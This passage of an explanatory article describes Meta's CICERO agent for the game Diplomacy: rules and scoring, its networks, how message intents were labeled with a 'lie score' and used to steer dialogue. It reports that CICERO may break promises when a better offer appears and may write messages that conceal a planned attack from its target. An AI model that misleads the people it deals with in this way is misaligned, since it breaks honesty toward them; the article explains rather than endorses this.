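# CICERO, the Diplomacy-playing agent: dialogue, planning and message timing

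## The game of Diplomacy and why it is hard for machines

CICERO is an AI agent that Meta built to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once. Between August and October 2022 it played 40 games in an anonymous online league, writing its own messages in English to people who had not been told that one of the players was a machine. It scored more than twice the human average, as Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues reported in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, the *Science* paper that introduced the agent.

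### The rules

Allan Calhamer devised Diplomacy in 1954 and published it in 1959. Each player commands one of seven European powers in the years before the First World War: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. The map has 75 regions, 34 of which are supply centers, and a player who reaches 18 centers wins outright. A player may keep one army or fleet for each center, so players gain and lose units as centers change hands. Russia starts with four centers and every other power with three, which leaves twelve neutral centers to fight over in the opening turns.

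All units have the same strength, and only one can occupy a region at a time. Under Wizards of the Coast's *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2008), the only element of chance is the random draw for powers at the start.

Each turn a player gives every unit one of four orders. A unit that holds stays where it is. A unit that moves tries to enter a neighboring region. A unit that supports stays put and lends its strength to another unit's move or defense, if it could itself have moved into the region in dispute. A fleet at sea can convoy an army from one coast to another. An action is the full set of orders that one player submits for a turn. All players reveal their actions together. When units collide, the side with more support prevails, and equal forces produce a standoff in which neither moves.

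The players talk in private before these movement turns, which come in spring and fall of each game year. They may say anything, and none of it binds them.

A small example shows why they bother. Suppose that a German army stands in Bohemia, next door to Vienna, and Austria wants it gone. Austria has an army in Vienna and nothing else in reach. If that army attacks alone, one unit meets one unit and nothing moves. But an Italian army in Tyrolia also borders Bohemia. If Italy orders it to support the Austrian move, the attack has a strength of two against one, the German army must retreat or disband, and the Austrian army walks in. Only Italy can make the attack work, so Austria has to ask. (Bakhtin and colleagues use this same pair of Austrian and Italian orders in their diagram of CICERO.)

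Now suppose Italy lies. Tyrolia also borders Trieste, an Austrian supply center. Italy promises the support, and Austria, no longer worried about Trieste, sends its fleet from there down the coast to Albania. Italy then orders the army in Tyrolia into Trieste. Without Italy's support, the attack on Bohemia fails at one against one, and the Italian army enters Trieste unopposed. If this happens in the fall, when centers change hands, and nothing else has changed, Italy gains a unit and Austria loses one. The lie has no immediate downside for Italy, but it may hurt Italy later, because everyone can read the orders afterwards and Austria has six or seven more game years to remember them.

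Even if Austria and Italy keep their word, Germany can cut the Italian support by attacking Tyrolia from Munich, whether or not the attack dislodges the Italian army. So the two allies have good reason to keep their conversation secret from Germany. The rulebook openly includes deception in an example of how one stationary unit can block a queue of others. In the example, Russia falsely tells Germany that an army will leave Prussia, then orders it to hold.

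### Blitz games and scoring

A face-to-face game of Diplomacy takes an evening. The rulebook allows 30 minutes of negotiation before the first turn and 15 before each later one. CICERO played blitz games, an online format with five-minute negotiation turns, in which a game fits into two hours.

Its games also had a fixed stopping point, the end of the game year 1908, according to the *Science* paper's supplement, *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022). Play begins in 1901, so a full game has 16 negotiation turns and at most 80 minutes of talk. The rules allow no dialogue during retreats or during the winter turns, when players add and remove units.

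Outright wins are uncommon. A solo winner takes 100% of the score and the others get nothing; otherwise the league used sum-of-squares scoring, in which a player's share is proportional to the square of the number of centers that the player holds:

score of player *i* = Cᵢ² / (C₁² + C₂² + … + C₇²)

If a game ends with five survivors on 10, 8, 7, 5 and 4 centers, the squares of their center counts add up to 254, so the leader, here France, scores 100/254, or 39.4%. If France had taken one more center from Italy, the sum would be 268 and France would score 121/268, or 45.1%.

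| Power | Centers | Score | Centers after one capture | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 10 | 39.4% | 11 | 45.1% |
| Turkey | 8 | 25.2% | 8 | 23.9% |
| England | 7 | 19.3% | 7 | 18.3% |
| Russia | 5 | 9.8% | 5 | 9.3% |
| Italy | 4 | 6.3% | 3 | 3.4% |

A single center is worth almost six points to France. Turkey, England and Russia all get smaller shares although nobody touched their centers, which gives them a reason to unite against a leader even when the leader is attacking someone else. Under the other common system, draw-size scoring, each of the five survivors would get 20% and the center would have made no difference. Since the seven shares always total 100%, the average share is one seventh, or 14.3%.

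### Some terms from machine learning

CICERO's parts are mostly neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable values. A training program tunes these values until the outputs fit a set of examples. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. It writes sentences by repeatedly picking a likely next piece.

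A policy is a probability distribution over the actions a player might take. For Italy in the example above, a policy might put 60% on supporting Austria, 25% on entering Trieste and the rest on other plans. A value function is a network that estimates each player's expected final score from a position. A good value function should give Austria a lower score after it loses Trieste.

An imitation model learns to predict what human players did or wrote in past games, a method also called behavioral cloning. It needs a large record of human play, and it learns the players' mistakes along with their skill. Reinforcement learning needs no examples to copy. The program tries actions, receives a reward (in Diplomacy, its score) and shifts toward the actions that earned more. In self-play, the agent practices against copies of itself, so it can play as many games as it needs without human opponents.

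### Why methods from chess do not carry over

Self-play did very well in chess, Go and poker. Most of its famous successes came in two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other side's loss. In such games, certain self-play algorithms converge to a policy that no opponent can beat on average, however that opponent learned to play, as long as the game is balanced. Talking is also pointless in these games, because neither side has a reason to help the other.

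Diplomacy is also zero-sum, in that the seven players' scores have a fixed total, but the number of players makes it difficult. Austria and Italy can both gain at Germany's expense, so a move's value depends on what a partner will understand, expect and go along with. Partners can understand each other in many workable ways, and human players use only some of them.

Even in no-press Diplomacy, where players submit orders but cannot exchange messages, people communicate through the orders themselves. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes how a player can propose an alliance by supporting a neighbor's unit, or a draw by trying to convoy a unit to Switzerland, which no unit may enter. Nothing in the rules gives the Swiss convoy that meaning, and an agent that had only played copies of itself would have no reason to discover it. It could just as well settle on signals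 that no human can read, which is why self-play alone produces poor partners for people. The problem is far worse when players can talk freely, because such an agent would almost certainly never arrive at English.

Diplomacy also has too many possible moves for a program to list, let alone examine. Paquette and colleagues count 26 possible orders per unit on average, so a player with ten units has roughly 26¹⁰, or about 140 trillion, possible actions, and the other six players are choosing at the same moment. A program also cannot always play the move that looks best, because an opponent who can predict a move can prepare for it. Good play may therefore have to be partly random.

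Dialogue adds further demands. CICERO sent and received an average of 292 messages per game, and each message it wrote had to be consistent with the board, its plans and what it had already told that player. A mistake can ruin a joint attack that depends on exact orders. A player who notices it may ask for an explanation, which gives the agent another chance to make a mistake, or may accept another neighbor's offer instead. Even an agent with flawless English would have to judge which promises to believe, while negotiating with people who have good reason to doubt its own.

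### Earlier programs

Attempts to automate Diplomacy are almost as old as the game. Danny Loeb passes on a legend that the first postal game, in 1963, included an automaton, which was eliminated in the game year 1903. In 1989 Kraus, Ephrati and Lehmann presented a negotiating program that they had spent three years developing at Hebrew University. *Designing and Building a Negotiating Automated Agent* (1995) reports that this line of work led to a player, Diplomat, that consistently did better than humans. Programs of that generation used hand-written reasoning and typically negotiated through a fixed code of proposals, such as an alliance or a specific order, so the result is little evidence of skill in free conversation. Neural networks arrived in 2019 with DipNet, an imitation model that Paquette and colleagues trained on more than 150,000 human games. It beat the leading rule-based programs,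 though only at no-press Diplomacy, the silent variant, which the next agents also played. Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, combined imitation with a search over the current turn's actions. Their SearchBot averaged 26.6% over 116 anonymous games and ranked 17th of 901 no-press players on a popular website. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) used a form of self-play that limited drift from human habits, and its agent was stronger than pure imitation but weaker than agents that search. DORA, the agent of *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), learned without human data. It was superhuman in a two-player version of the game but played the seven-player game poorly with anyone but copies of itself. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy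 via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, entered two versions of an agent named Diplodocus in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. The two came first and third in a ranking that adjusts for the strength of the opposition. The margins of error were too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best humans, but it clearly belonged among the experts in the tournament.

Diplodocus could choose moves at expert level, but like DipNet, SearchBot and DORA, it played only the silent variant and could not send messages to the other players.

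### The webDiplomacy data

For CICERO, Meta obtained records of 125,261 games from webDiplomacy.net, a site where people play online. Of those games, 40,408 contained dialogue, with 12,901,662 messages in total, or an average of about 320 in each of those games. The games without dialogue were still useful as a record of how people move. DipNet's earlier collection included about 105,000 games in which players could talk privately, but it left out their messages, so a program trained on it could learn how people moved after negotiating but not how they negotiated.

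The messages were private conversations that players had not written for researchers. According to Brown and colleagues, webDiplomacy de-identified the accounts and automatically redacted personal information before handing over the data. In a check against 100 games redacted by hand, the software caught everything the human readers had marked. Meta allowed only the project's researchers to access the messages and said that it would not release them.

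A model trained on such a record also learns its unwanted patterns. Masculine forms made up 75% of the gendered and neutral third-person pronouns in the data, and feminine forms made up 1%. CICERO in turn tended to overuse "he" and "him" for other players.

A gap in the data also mattered a good deal for the design. The records show what a player wrote and later ordered, but not what the player was planning when writing. The orders can differ from the message because the player lied or because a later message changed the player's mind. A model that learns only from the messages and final orders has no direct way to tell these cases from an honest statement of a plan.

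## CICERO's networks and how they pass information to each other

CICERO works around this gap by separating planning from writing. A planner chooses orders, and a language model writes messages to fit them. Meta AI's *AI at Meta presents Cicero* describes two central elements, a controllable dialogue model and a planning engine. That description is accurate but leaves out much of the system, which runs more than twenty neural networks during a game. Most of them share one basic design.

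### One design with three uses

CICERO uses an encoder-decoder model, a network in which one part reads an input text and another produces an output step by step. Both parts are transformers, networks whose layers let each position in a text draw on information from other positions. A program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

The encoder turns each token into a long list of numbers. It works in both directions, so the numbers for a word depend on what follows it as well as on what precedes it. In a request for support into Bulgaria, the numbers for "support" can already reflect the destination. The decoder then works from left to right. At each step it combines the encoder's numbers with the tokens produced so far and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program picks one and continues until it reaches an end marker. The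 probability of a whole output *y*, given an input *x*, is the product of the steps:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The same calculation can therefore generate a new text or score an existing one, and CICERO needs both.

Lewis, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *BART*, trained such a network to restore ordinary text that they had damaged. They replaced each chosen stretch of words with a single blank, so the network had to work out how many words were missing as well as which ones. BART-large has 12 encoder layers and 12 decoder layers.

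CICERO generates its messages with a larger related model called R2C2, which has 2.7 billion parameters and 22 layers in each part. Shuster, Komeili and colleagues (2022) built R2C2 for a chatbot that searches the internet, described in *Language Models that Seek for Knowledge*. They trained it on the same restoration task, using about 100 billion tokens of general text and a large collection of Reddit discussions. In their chatbot, a single trained network wrote the search query, picked out useful facts from the results and wrote the reply. The CICERO team also used one design for several jobs, but trained a separate network for each.

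Writing messages is the most obvious of these jobs. The team took R2C2 and trained it further on the webDiplomacy conversations.

Orders can also be written as text. In CICERO's notation, `A VEN TRI` orders the army in Venice to move to Trieste, and `F TUN H` orders the fleet in Tunis to hold. A BART-large model can learn to write these strings as it does sentences. The model also provides a policy, because the formula above gives a probability for any complete action. Suppose the model gives Italy's first order a probability of 0.9, the second 0.8 given the first, and the third 0.5 given the first two. The whole action then has a probability of 0.36. The team trained these models to write messages before orders, which gave them a better start than plain BART in relating messages to orders.

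The third task is classification, which outputs a category instead of text. The encoder processes the input as usual, but the decoder receives only a start marker. An added linear layer then computes a score for each category as a weighted sum of the decoder's output numbers. The filters that detect nonsense have two categories, genuine human message and corrupted message. The message scheduler predicts whether a player would write to a given recipient and, if so, after how long. It has one category for each waiting time on a list and another for not writing.

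### The board network

The planner also depends on a network that receives a numerical description of the map and no text. This network has to evaluate a very large number of hypothetical positions.

The network represents the map as 81 locations, made up of 75 regions and six separate coasts. For each location, 38 numbers record facts such as whether an army is there, who owns it and who controls the supply center. The network receives these for the current board and the previous one, plus 202 numbers for recent orders and another 202 for any orders the planner assumes for the current turn. That makes 480 numbers per location, which a first layer compresses to 224. The program then adds one row of 224 numbers for each player and one for general facts such as the season, the year and the scoring system.

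A transformer encoder with ten blocks processes the resulting 89 rows and passes its output to a decoder and a value head. The decoder is an LSTM (long short-term memory network), an older type of network that carries a running summary from one step to the next. It produces orders one at a time for all seven players, so the predicted order for an Italian army can depend on the order just predicted for an Austrian one. The value head produces the seven players' expected final scores, which add up to 1.

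The slots for assumed orders let the planner fix Austria's and Italy's orders, for example, and get a prediction of what the other five players would do alongside them. The network has no access to what those five have said to each other. But it learned from games in which people negotiated before moving, so it can still predict that two players' orders will fit together.

### The full set of models

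Brown and colleagues list eleven kinds of model, four of which were used only in training. In the table, "board" means the position and recent orders, and "talk" means the conversations the relevant player can see.

| Model | Input | Output | Used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue model (R2C2) | Board, talk, intent | A message | In play |
| Intent annotation model (BART-large) | Board, talk up to a given message | Orders that the message implies | Training only |
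| Imitation intent model (BART-large) | Board, talk | Orders that a human's next message would probably imply | In play |
| Nonsense filters (16 BART-large classifiers) | A candidate message and varying amounts of context | Probability that the message is nonsense | In play |
| Weak and denoising models (BART-large) | Damaged messages or very limited context | Flawed messages for training the filters | Training only |
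| Message scheduler (BART-large classifier) | Board, talk | Whether and when to write to a player | In play, for whether only |
| Dialogue-conditional imitation model (BART-large) | Board, talk | Likely orders of every player | In play |
| Imitation policy (board network) | Board | Likely human orders | Training only |
| Imitation value model (board network) | Board | Expected scores | Training only |
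| Reinforcement-learning policy (board network) | Board, any assumed orders | Likely orders of all players | In play |
| Reinforcement-learning value function (board network) | Board | Expected scores | In play |

An intent, in the first row, is the set of planned actions for the sender and recipient that a message is written to express. The dialogue-conditional imitation model supplies the anchor policy, which imitates human play, and the planner is penalized for departing from it. Conversation affects CICERO's moves mainly through this model. If Italy promises support, the model's predictions change and the planner uses the new ones.

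### How a position becomes text

Before a language network can use a position, the program has to write it out. The supplement gives a complete training example, with machine-written dialogue, in which Turkey is about to message Austria in the fall of 1902. These are some of its parts:

| Part of the input | Excerpt | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Order history | `A SER BUL` | In the spring, Austria ordered its army in Serbia to Bulgaria |
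| Current units | `F GRE` | Austria has a fleet in Greece |
| Recipient's planned orders | `F GRE S F AEG ION` | Austria's fleet in Greece supports Turkey's fleet from the Aegean Sea into the Ionian Sea |
| Sender's planned orders | `F AEG ION` | Turkey makes that move |
| Time since last message | `6225` | 6,225 seconds, or about an hour and three quarters |
| Turn, sender and rating | `F1902M TURKEY 5` | Fall 1902 movement turn; Turkey is writing; Turkey's player is in the top rating group |
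| Game settings | `ANON 1440min SOS` | Anonymous players, 24-hour turns, sum-of-squares scoring |

The input also contains the earlier messages, everyone's supply centers and a list of players who have voted for a draw. The network has to predict Turkey's next message, which here begins "i want you to support me into the ION". The planned orders include that support. From many such examples, the network learns to use the planned orders to predict what a message will say, which later allows the planner to control the network's messages.

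During play, the planner supplies the planned orders for the current turn. The program always enters a rating of 5, which represents roughly the top fifth of players, so that the model imitates the better ones. The scheduler and the models that predict orders get the same kind of text without the planned orders.

All of this input has to fit into 2,048 tokens. R2C2 originally accepted 1,024, and the team doubled that limit before training the model on Diplomacy. They also added 109 tokens to its vocabulary for the names of powers and places and other common pieces of the input. Using one token for a place name instead of several presumably leaves more room for conversation.

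Even so, a whole game does not fit in the language models' input. The CICERO team, answering questions on Reddit as MetaAI_Official in December 2022, said the models typically received only a few turns of dialogue. By 1905, a promise from 1902 may well have dropped out of the input, though a human ally might still remember it. None of the eleven models keeps a separate record of old promises.

### From an incoming message to the final orders

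In the architecture diagram by Bakhtin and colleagues, CICERO plays Austria and has asked Italy to support an attack from Vienna on Bohemia. Italy asks for support into Bulgaria in return.

The program adds Italy's message to the conversation and drops any reply to Italy that it was still preparing. The scheduler then uses the updated conversation and board to predict whether a human in Austria's position would write to Italy again this turn. Suppose it predicts that they would.

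The dialogue-conditional imitation model processes the same conversation and predicts each player's likely orders. Austrian support for a move to Bulgaria might have been unlikely before Italy's request, but it should now be more likely, because people often agree to such exchanges. The planner keeps a shortlist of 35 actions for each player. Some come from the imitation model and others from the board network's policy, which can add strong moves that nobody has mentioned.

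The planner then tries out pairs of actions, one for Austria and one for Italy. For each pair, it uses the board network to fill in the other five players' orders, a simulator applies the rules of the game, and the value function scores the resulting position. An algorithm called piKL, which balances expected score against closeness to the anchor policy, uses many such trials to predict what Italy will do. The planner makes a similar prediction for each of the other players and chooses a single action for Austria in response. Suppose this action moves the army in Vienna to Bohemia and has the army in Serbia support Italy's move from Greece to Bulgaria.

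CICERO then forms an intent by pairing its own action with one that Italy might plausibly play and that would serve Austria well. In this example, Italy's unit in Tyrolia supports the attack on Bohemia. The imitation intent model adds likely orders for both players up to the next movement turn. The dialogue model receives all of this as text and writes several candidate messages. In the diagram, one of them agrees to Italy's request and mentions that the unit in Serbia has the order to support.

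Filters remove candidate messages that make no sense, contradict the plan or look strategically harmful. CICERO sends one of the remaining messages after a fixed delay of 15 seconds or the computing time, whichever is longer. The scheduler's predicted waiting time does not affect this delay.

The reply is added to the conversation, and the planner runs again, as it does whenever CICERO sends or receives a message. When the turn ends, CICERO submits its latest calculated action. Nothing in this process binds CICERO to its promise to Italy. The promise makes Austrian support for Bulgaria more likely under the anchor policy, and this favors keeping it, but a better offer from Russia could still lead the planner to a different action. If the turn then ended, Italy would not receive the support and might not be warned.

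In the league games, a separate copy of this process handled each of the six conversations, and only messages from the other player in that conversation could interrupt it. This kept frequent messages from Russia, for example, from delaying a reply to Italy indefinitely, but the reply might be based on a slightly outdated plan.

### What the separation gained

The planner gave the language model a set of legal orders, so the model did not have to work out which moves were legal or wise. To see how much the different inputs helped, the team had two expert players rate messages written for 126 situations. A model given only the conversation wrote messages consistent with the board 61.9% of the time. Adding the board and past orders raised this to 84.1%, and adding intents raised it to 87.3%. Most of this gain came from describing the board in text, while intents did more to keep messages in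 line with the plan. The two experts belonged to the project and had picked the situations themselves, but they did not know which model had written which message.

The plans are also easy to inspect, because anyone who knows the notation can read an intent and compare it with the message CICERO wrote from it. This is much harder with a system that goes straight from a conversation to a reply. The reasons for a plan are harder to see, because the value function's seven numbers are the only explanation of why CICERO prefers one position to another.

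CICERO's parts can also be trained, replaced and tested separately. When the researchers swapped the value function for one trained only on human games and left the rest of CICERO alone, its average score against six simple imitation agents fell from 32.0% to 25.8%. *Diplomacy Cicero and Diplodocus*, the guide to an adapted version of the released code, describes a mode that advises a human player with any combination of suggested messages, suggested moves and predictions of opponents' moves. According to the guide, outsiders can repeat the reinforcement learning from the released models without any human games, but they cannot retrain the language models without the private messages.

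The same simulated games do not show that intents improved CICERO's score. A version without intents or filters scored slightly higher against the imitation agents, at 35.5%. According to Brown and colleagues, this was because it sent more messages, and the imitation agents became friendlier to anyone who wrote to them a lot, almost regardless of what the messages said. Against six copies of CICERO, the version without intents scored 14.5%, nearly the same as CICERO's 14.3%. People would probably have been less patient with nonsense, but the team did not test such a version on them because, according to MetaAI_Official, it would frustrate the players and they would soon recognize it as a machine.

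### What the separation cost

Within days of CICERO's announcement, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis objected in a Communications of the ACM essay that a system with this many specialized parts takes a lot of human labor, much of it tied to one game. They admired the result, but pointed out that a self-play program for Go could move to a larger board with little new human work, whereas CICERO would need a new collection of human games. They guessed that even a change to the rules of Diplomacy would mean retraining almost from scratch. CICERO's design supports them, at least for a new map, because the board network has a fixed set of 81 locations, the language models have place names in their vocabulary, and the human games all use the old map.

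The scheduler had no access to intents, partly because the team wanted it to run in parallel with other work, so it could predict that Austria would not message Italy on a turn when Austria's whole plan depended on Italian support. The team patched this with a hand-written rule that made CICERO try to send a message when its initial plan involved support, a convoy or a joint attack with another player.

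Reinforcement learning used no dialogue, because simulating conversations in every practice game would have taken a great deal of computation. The value function can learn that neighbors in a certain position tend to cooperate, since its training stayed close to the moves of people who had talked, but it can't account for what the neighbors in a particular game have said. Austria gets the same expected score in two games with the same board and recent orders, even if Italy is a contented ally in one and has just sworn revenge in the other. The planner can adjust its prediction of Italy's orders for the current turn, but the estimated value of the position after that turn doesn't reflect the quarrel.

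The intent was the most limited connection between the networks because it could express only moves. It could represent "Support me into Bohemia", but not an apology, a question asked to test someone's loyalty, or an explanation of last year's attack. CICERO could still write such messages, because people in its training data did, but the planner could not request them. The team considered intents that would specify a tone or refer to a third player's moves. These would have been harder to label in the human messages and for the planner to choose, and they might have put the language model in situations unlike its training data.

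The planner also modeled the effects of dialogue only for the current turn, so it could not account for the goodwill that a favor to Italy might earn in later years. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), an outside evaluation of CICERO's play, found its communication more transactional than that of top human players, who rely more on building alliances. A system whose plans consist of orders would be expected to communicate this way, but the evaluation did not test a version with richer intents, and CICERO's limited memory of past conversations may also have contributed.

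## Training a dialogue model to express a plan

CICERO's dialogue model learned from 12.9 million messages by human players, who had not recorded the plans behind them. To train the model to write from a plan, the CICERO team first had to infer a likely plan for each message. The team did this automatically, using a network that predicts orders from conversations.

### What an intent is

Bakhtin and colleagues define the intent of a message as the actions that its sender and recipient would most likely take if they exchanged no further messages. An intent runs from the current turn through the next movement turn. For a message sent in fall 1902, it contains both players' fall orders, any retreats, the units they add or remove in winter, and their spring 1903 orders.

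This definition concerns what the two players would do, but the team also wanted each label to match the message's content. The players' actions and the content usually agree when a message is honest. But if Italy promises to support Austria's attack on Bohemia while secretly planning to take Trieste, Italy's most likely action is the attack on Trieste. The team designed its labeling method to use the promised support in such cases.

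### Problems with simpler methods

A model that only imitates webDiplomacy's players will miss the joint attacks that they tend to miss. It also makes mistakes that no experienced player would make. In the SuperDataScience podcast interview *Astonishing CICERO negotiates and builds trust with humans using natural language* (2023), team member Alexander Holden Miller said, for example, that a language model trained only on Diplomacy conversations would suggest convoying a fleet, which the rules do not allow, or moving a unit to a region it could not reach. He doubted that enough Diplomacy data exists to train these errors away.

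The model therefore needed a plan along with each message. Players change their plans during a turn, so the orders that two players submit at the end of it are often the wrong plans to attach to their messages in the training data. In an example from Bakhtin and colleagues, England offers to use its North Sea fleet to support the French army in Belgium. France replies that this army is moving to Holland, and England agrees to support the move instead. The final orders fit England's second message, but attaching them to the first would pair an offer to defend Belgium with an attack on Holland.

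Lies do more damage. If Italy's promise of support were labeled with Italy's real orders, training would pair a plan to enter Trieste with a friendly offer to help Austria. From enough such examples, the model would learn to write friendly offers when its plan was to attack. Even if lies were too rare for that, the model would learn only a weak link between plans and messages, and the planner would lose some control over what the model writes.

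Researchers can also ask people for their plans. For *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, the outside evaluation of CICERO, human players entered their intended moves before each round of negotiation, which produced 1,328 plans over 24 games. That is far too few to train a language model, and a plan recorded at the start of a turn does not show how a player's intentions change with each message. Researchers also could not ask the players of the old webDiplomacy games what they had planned.

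### Labeling the human messages

The team instead took the labels from a network it called the intent model, which predicts a player's orders from the board and the conversation. Its training examples came from the same webDiplomacy games, so they contained the lies and changes of plan that made the final orders poor labels. The team dealt with these in several steps.

To reduce the effect of lies, it removed the turns in which someone had probably lied. No one had marked the lies in the webDiplomacy data, so the team estimated them from how likely the victims were to complain. Brown and colleagues call the result a lie score:

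L(sₜ, Dₜ) = max over i, j of Σ P(i → j: m | sₜ₊₁, Dₜ), summed over all m in M

Here sₜ is the state of the game on turn *t*, and Dₜ is the conversation on that turn. M is a list of accusations such as "you lied to me last turn". P(i → j: m | sₜ₊₁, Dₜ) is the probability that player *i* would open the next turn by sending accusation *m* to player *j*, given the earlier conversation and the orders that everyone has now seen. A dialogue model trained without intents supplies these probabilities. For each pair of players, the program adds up the probabilities of all the accusations in M, then takes the highest total.

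Suppose Italy promises Austria support and then enters Trieste. To use invented numbers, the model might give the accusations a combined probability of 0.002 as Austria's next message to Italy, and at most 0.00001 for any other pair of players. The turn's lie score is then 0.002. If Italy had kept its promise, the score might have been 0.00001. Both scores are small because any exact sentence is improbable, but only the ranking matters, because the team removed the 5% of turns with the highest scores.

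The score actually measures how likely a player is to be accused of lying. A lie that does not hurt its victim may bring no complaint, and a player who changed plans in good faith may well be accused. Mistaking a change of plans for a lie does little harm here, since the player's orders do not match the conversation either way. Some lies surely remained among the other 95% of turns. A more direct method would have been to learn from known lies, such as those in *It Takes Two to Lie* (2020), a study for which Diplomacy players marked whether each message they sent was a lie, but the webDiplomacy players had not marked theirs.

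The team then used the trained network to label the messages one at a time. It cut off the conversation right after each message so that later changes of plan would not affect the label. For the sender's orders, the network received every message the sender had sent or received up to that point. For the recipient's orders, it received only the conversation between the two players, so it predicted what the recipient would do if they were coordinating only with the sender.

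A message that asks a question or makes an offer leaves the outcome open, so the team also added an invented exchange after it, in which each player told the other, "I've entered those orders." The network then predicted the orders of two players who had apparently reached an agreement. In the published example, England offered to support Belgium and France refused. The network received the offer and the two confirmations but not the refusal. It predicted that the English fleet would support the army in Belgium and that this army would hold, as England had proposed.

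The invented ending works because people usually confirm an agreement only after making one, so an imitation model given a confirmation predicts orders as if the agreement existed. This is useful for labeling, where the aim is to find out which orders would follow if both players accepted the message. In an agent playing the game, it would be a serious weakness. Meta AI (2022), in its announcement of CICERO, gave the example of an opponent who writes that they are glad the agent agreed to move its unit out of Paris. An agent that chose its moves by imitation alone might then leave Paris, even if this was a terrible move and it had agreed to nothing.

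As a result, the intent model labels most lies with the orders the liar promised. Suppose Italy promises to support the attack on Bohemia. The model has learned mainly from turns in which people did what they said, and it receives two messages confirming the deal, so it predicts that Italy will support the attack, whatever Italy did. The team removed suspicious turns only when training the intent model. The dialogue model later learned from nearly all the human messages, including false promises, but most of those were paired with the promised orders. It could therefore learn from a liar's wording without learning to say one thing while planning another.

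### How accurate the labels were

To test the labels, members of the team took 194 messages and wrote down by hand the orders each one expressed, such as a requested move from Munich to Burgundy. They then counted how often the network's prediction contained those orders. Each row of the table adds one step to the version above it, and the last column converts the percentages into approximate numbers of messages.

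| Version of the intent model | Predictions containing the hand-labeled orders | Misses out of 194 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 77% | 45 |
| Trained to write messages before predicting orders | 87% | 25 |
| Agreement messages inserted | 93% | 14 |
| Turns with the highest lie scores removed | 97% | 6 |

Starting from a network that could already write Diplomacy messages helped most, perhaps because it had learned the players' abbreviations and half-finished sentences. Removing suspicious turns corrected about eight more messages. This change is in the expected direction, but eight is a small number for judging the lie score.

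The test was also fairly lenient, because a prediction passed if it contained the orders in the message, whatever it predicted for the player's other units. The 97% therefore shows that the labels nearly always included the moves a message mentioned, but fewer of them may have been right in full.

Many messages mention no moves. Annotators for *More Victories, Less Cooperation* found no intended move in 4,412 of 8,878 pieces of Diplomacy conversation, or about half. CICERO's training data nevertheless has a full set of orders attached to every message, including small talk and promises to think about an offer. The dialogue model could learn from these examples that people with a plan often write about something else. An intent therefore influences what CICERO writes without requiring it to announce its orders.

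### Training on the labels

With the labels in place, the team trained R2C2 to predict each human message *y* from its context *x* and its intent *z*. The context is everything in the model's input except the planned orders. The training program adjusts the network to minimize the following loss for each message:

loss = −Σ log p(yₖ | x, z, y₁ … yₖ₋₁), summed over every token *k* in the message

The loss is small when the network gives a high probability to the words the person wrote. Without *z*, training this way would be ordinary imitation.

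In another example from Bakhtin and colleagues, England proposes that both players move into the English Channel, so that neither gets in. France declines because it needs its fleet elsewhere, and England replies that it will move to the North Sea instead. Nothing earlier in the conversation hints at the North Sea. Suppose, using invented probabilities, that a model without an intent gives the word "North" a probability of 0.2 at that point, which adds −ln 0.2, or 1.61, to the loss. If the intent *z* contains an order from London to the North Sea, a model that uses it might give the word a probability of 0.8, which adds only 0.22. Over millions of messages, reducing the loss trains the network to take words from the plan whenever the plan helps to predict them.

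Researchers call an input of this kind a control code. Others had used such codes to control the style of a chatbot's replies.

Bakhtin and colleagues demonstrate the effect of intents with a position in which CICERO plays England and has an army in Edinburgh. They gave the dialogue model three plans and had it write to France, Germany and Russia under each. When the plan was to convoy the army to Belgium with French and German help, the model wrote to both countries requesting support. When the plan was to send the army to Norway and support France into Belgium, it wrote to France offering that support. Under the third plan, England would send the army to Norway and move a fleet into the Barents Sea against Russia. The model's message to Germany mentioned both moves, but its message to Russia asked only whether Russia would mind an English army in Norway.

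The message to Russia was identical under the two Norwegian plans, though only one included the move against Russia. Human players seldom announce an attack to its target, and the model had learned the same habit. The message was true under both plans, but Russia could not tell from it which plan was in use.

### Choosing an intent during a game

In a game, CICERO needs an intent before it has a message. It could get one from the imitation intent model, which predicts the intent of the next message that a human would send. If it drew an intent from this model and then a message from the dialogue model, the result would be ordinary imitation of human conversation:

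p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, z) × p(z | x), summed over all intents *z*

The probability that a person sends message y in context x is p(z | x) times p(y | x, z), summed over all intents z. Here p(z | x) is the probability that the person has intent z, and p(y | x, z) is the probability of the message given that intent. CICERO keeps p(y | x, z), so it puts an intent into words as a person would, but it replaces p(z | x) and chooses what to propose based on its planner.

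CICERO's own half of the intent is the one action it currently plans to submit. Noam Brown, answering for MetaAI_Official, said this is always the case. A more attractive action might win over the recipient more easily, but the message would then describe moves CICERO did not mean to make. According to Bakhtin and colleagues, using the real plan makes CICERO as honest and as good at coordinating as this method allows. It does not guarantee a truthful message, and the plan can still change after CICERO sends the message.

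Using the real plan can also lead CICERO to reveal to an opponent where it is about to attack. And when CICERO plans to attack the person it is writing to, the dialogue model receives an intent unlike most of those in its training data, because people in that situation rarely describe their plans honestly. The model may then write something odd. The team relied on filters to catch the worst of these messages.

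The recipient's half takes more work, because CICERO has to find something worth asking for that the recipient might actually do. It compares two probability distributions over the recipient's possible actions. The planner's distribution covers what the recipient is likely to play, with some weight on moves that would be good for the recipient even if few people would think of them. The imitation intent model's distribution covers what people would be likely to write about. An action qualifies if its probability is at least one-tenth of the highest probability in each distribution:

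π(a) ≥ 0.1 × max π(a′)

CICERO chooses the qualifying action with the highest expected score for itself, assuming it plays its own planned action. If no action qualifies under both distributions, it uses the imitation intent model's most likely action.

Suppose CICERO plays Austria and plans to attack Bohemia from Vienna. Italy has armies in Tyrolia and Venice. The numbers in this table are invented.

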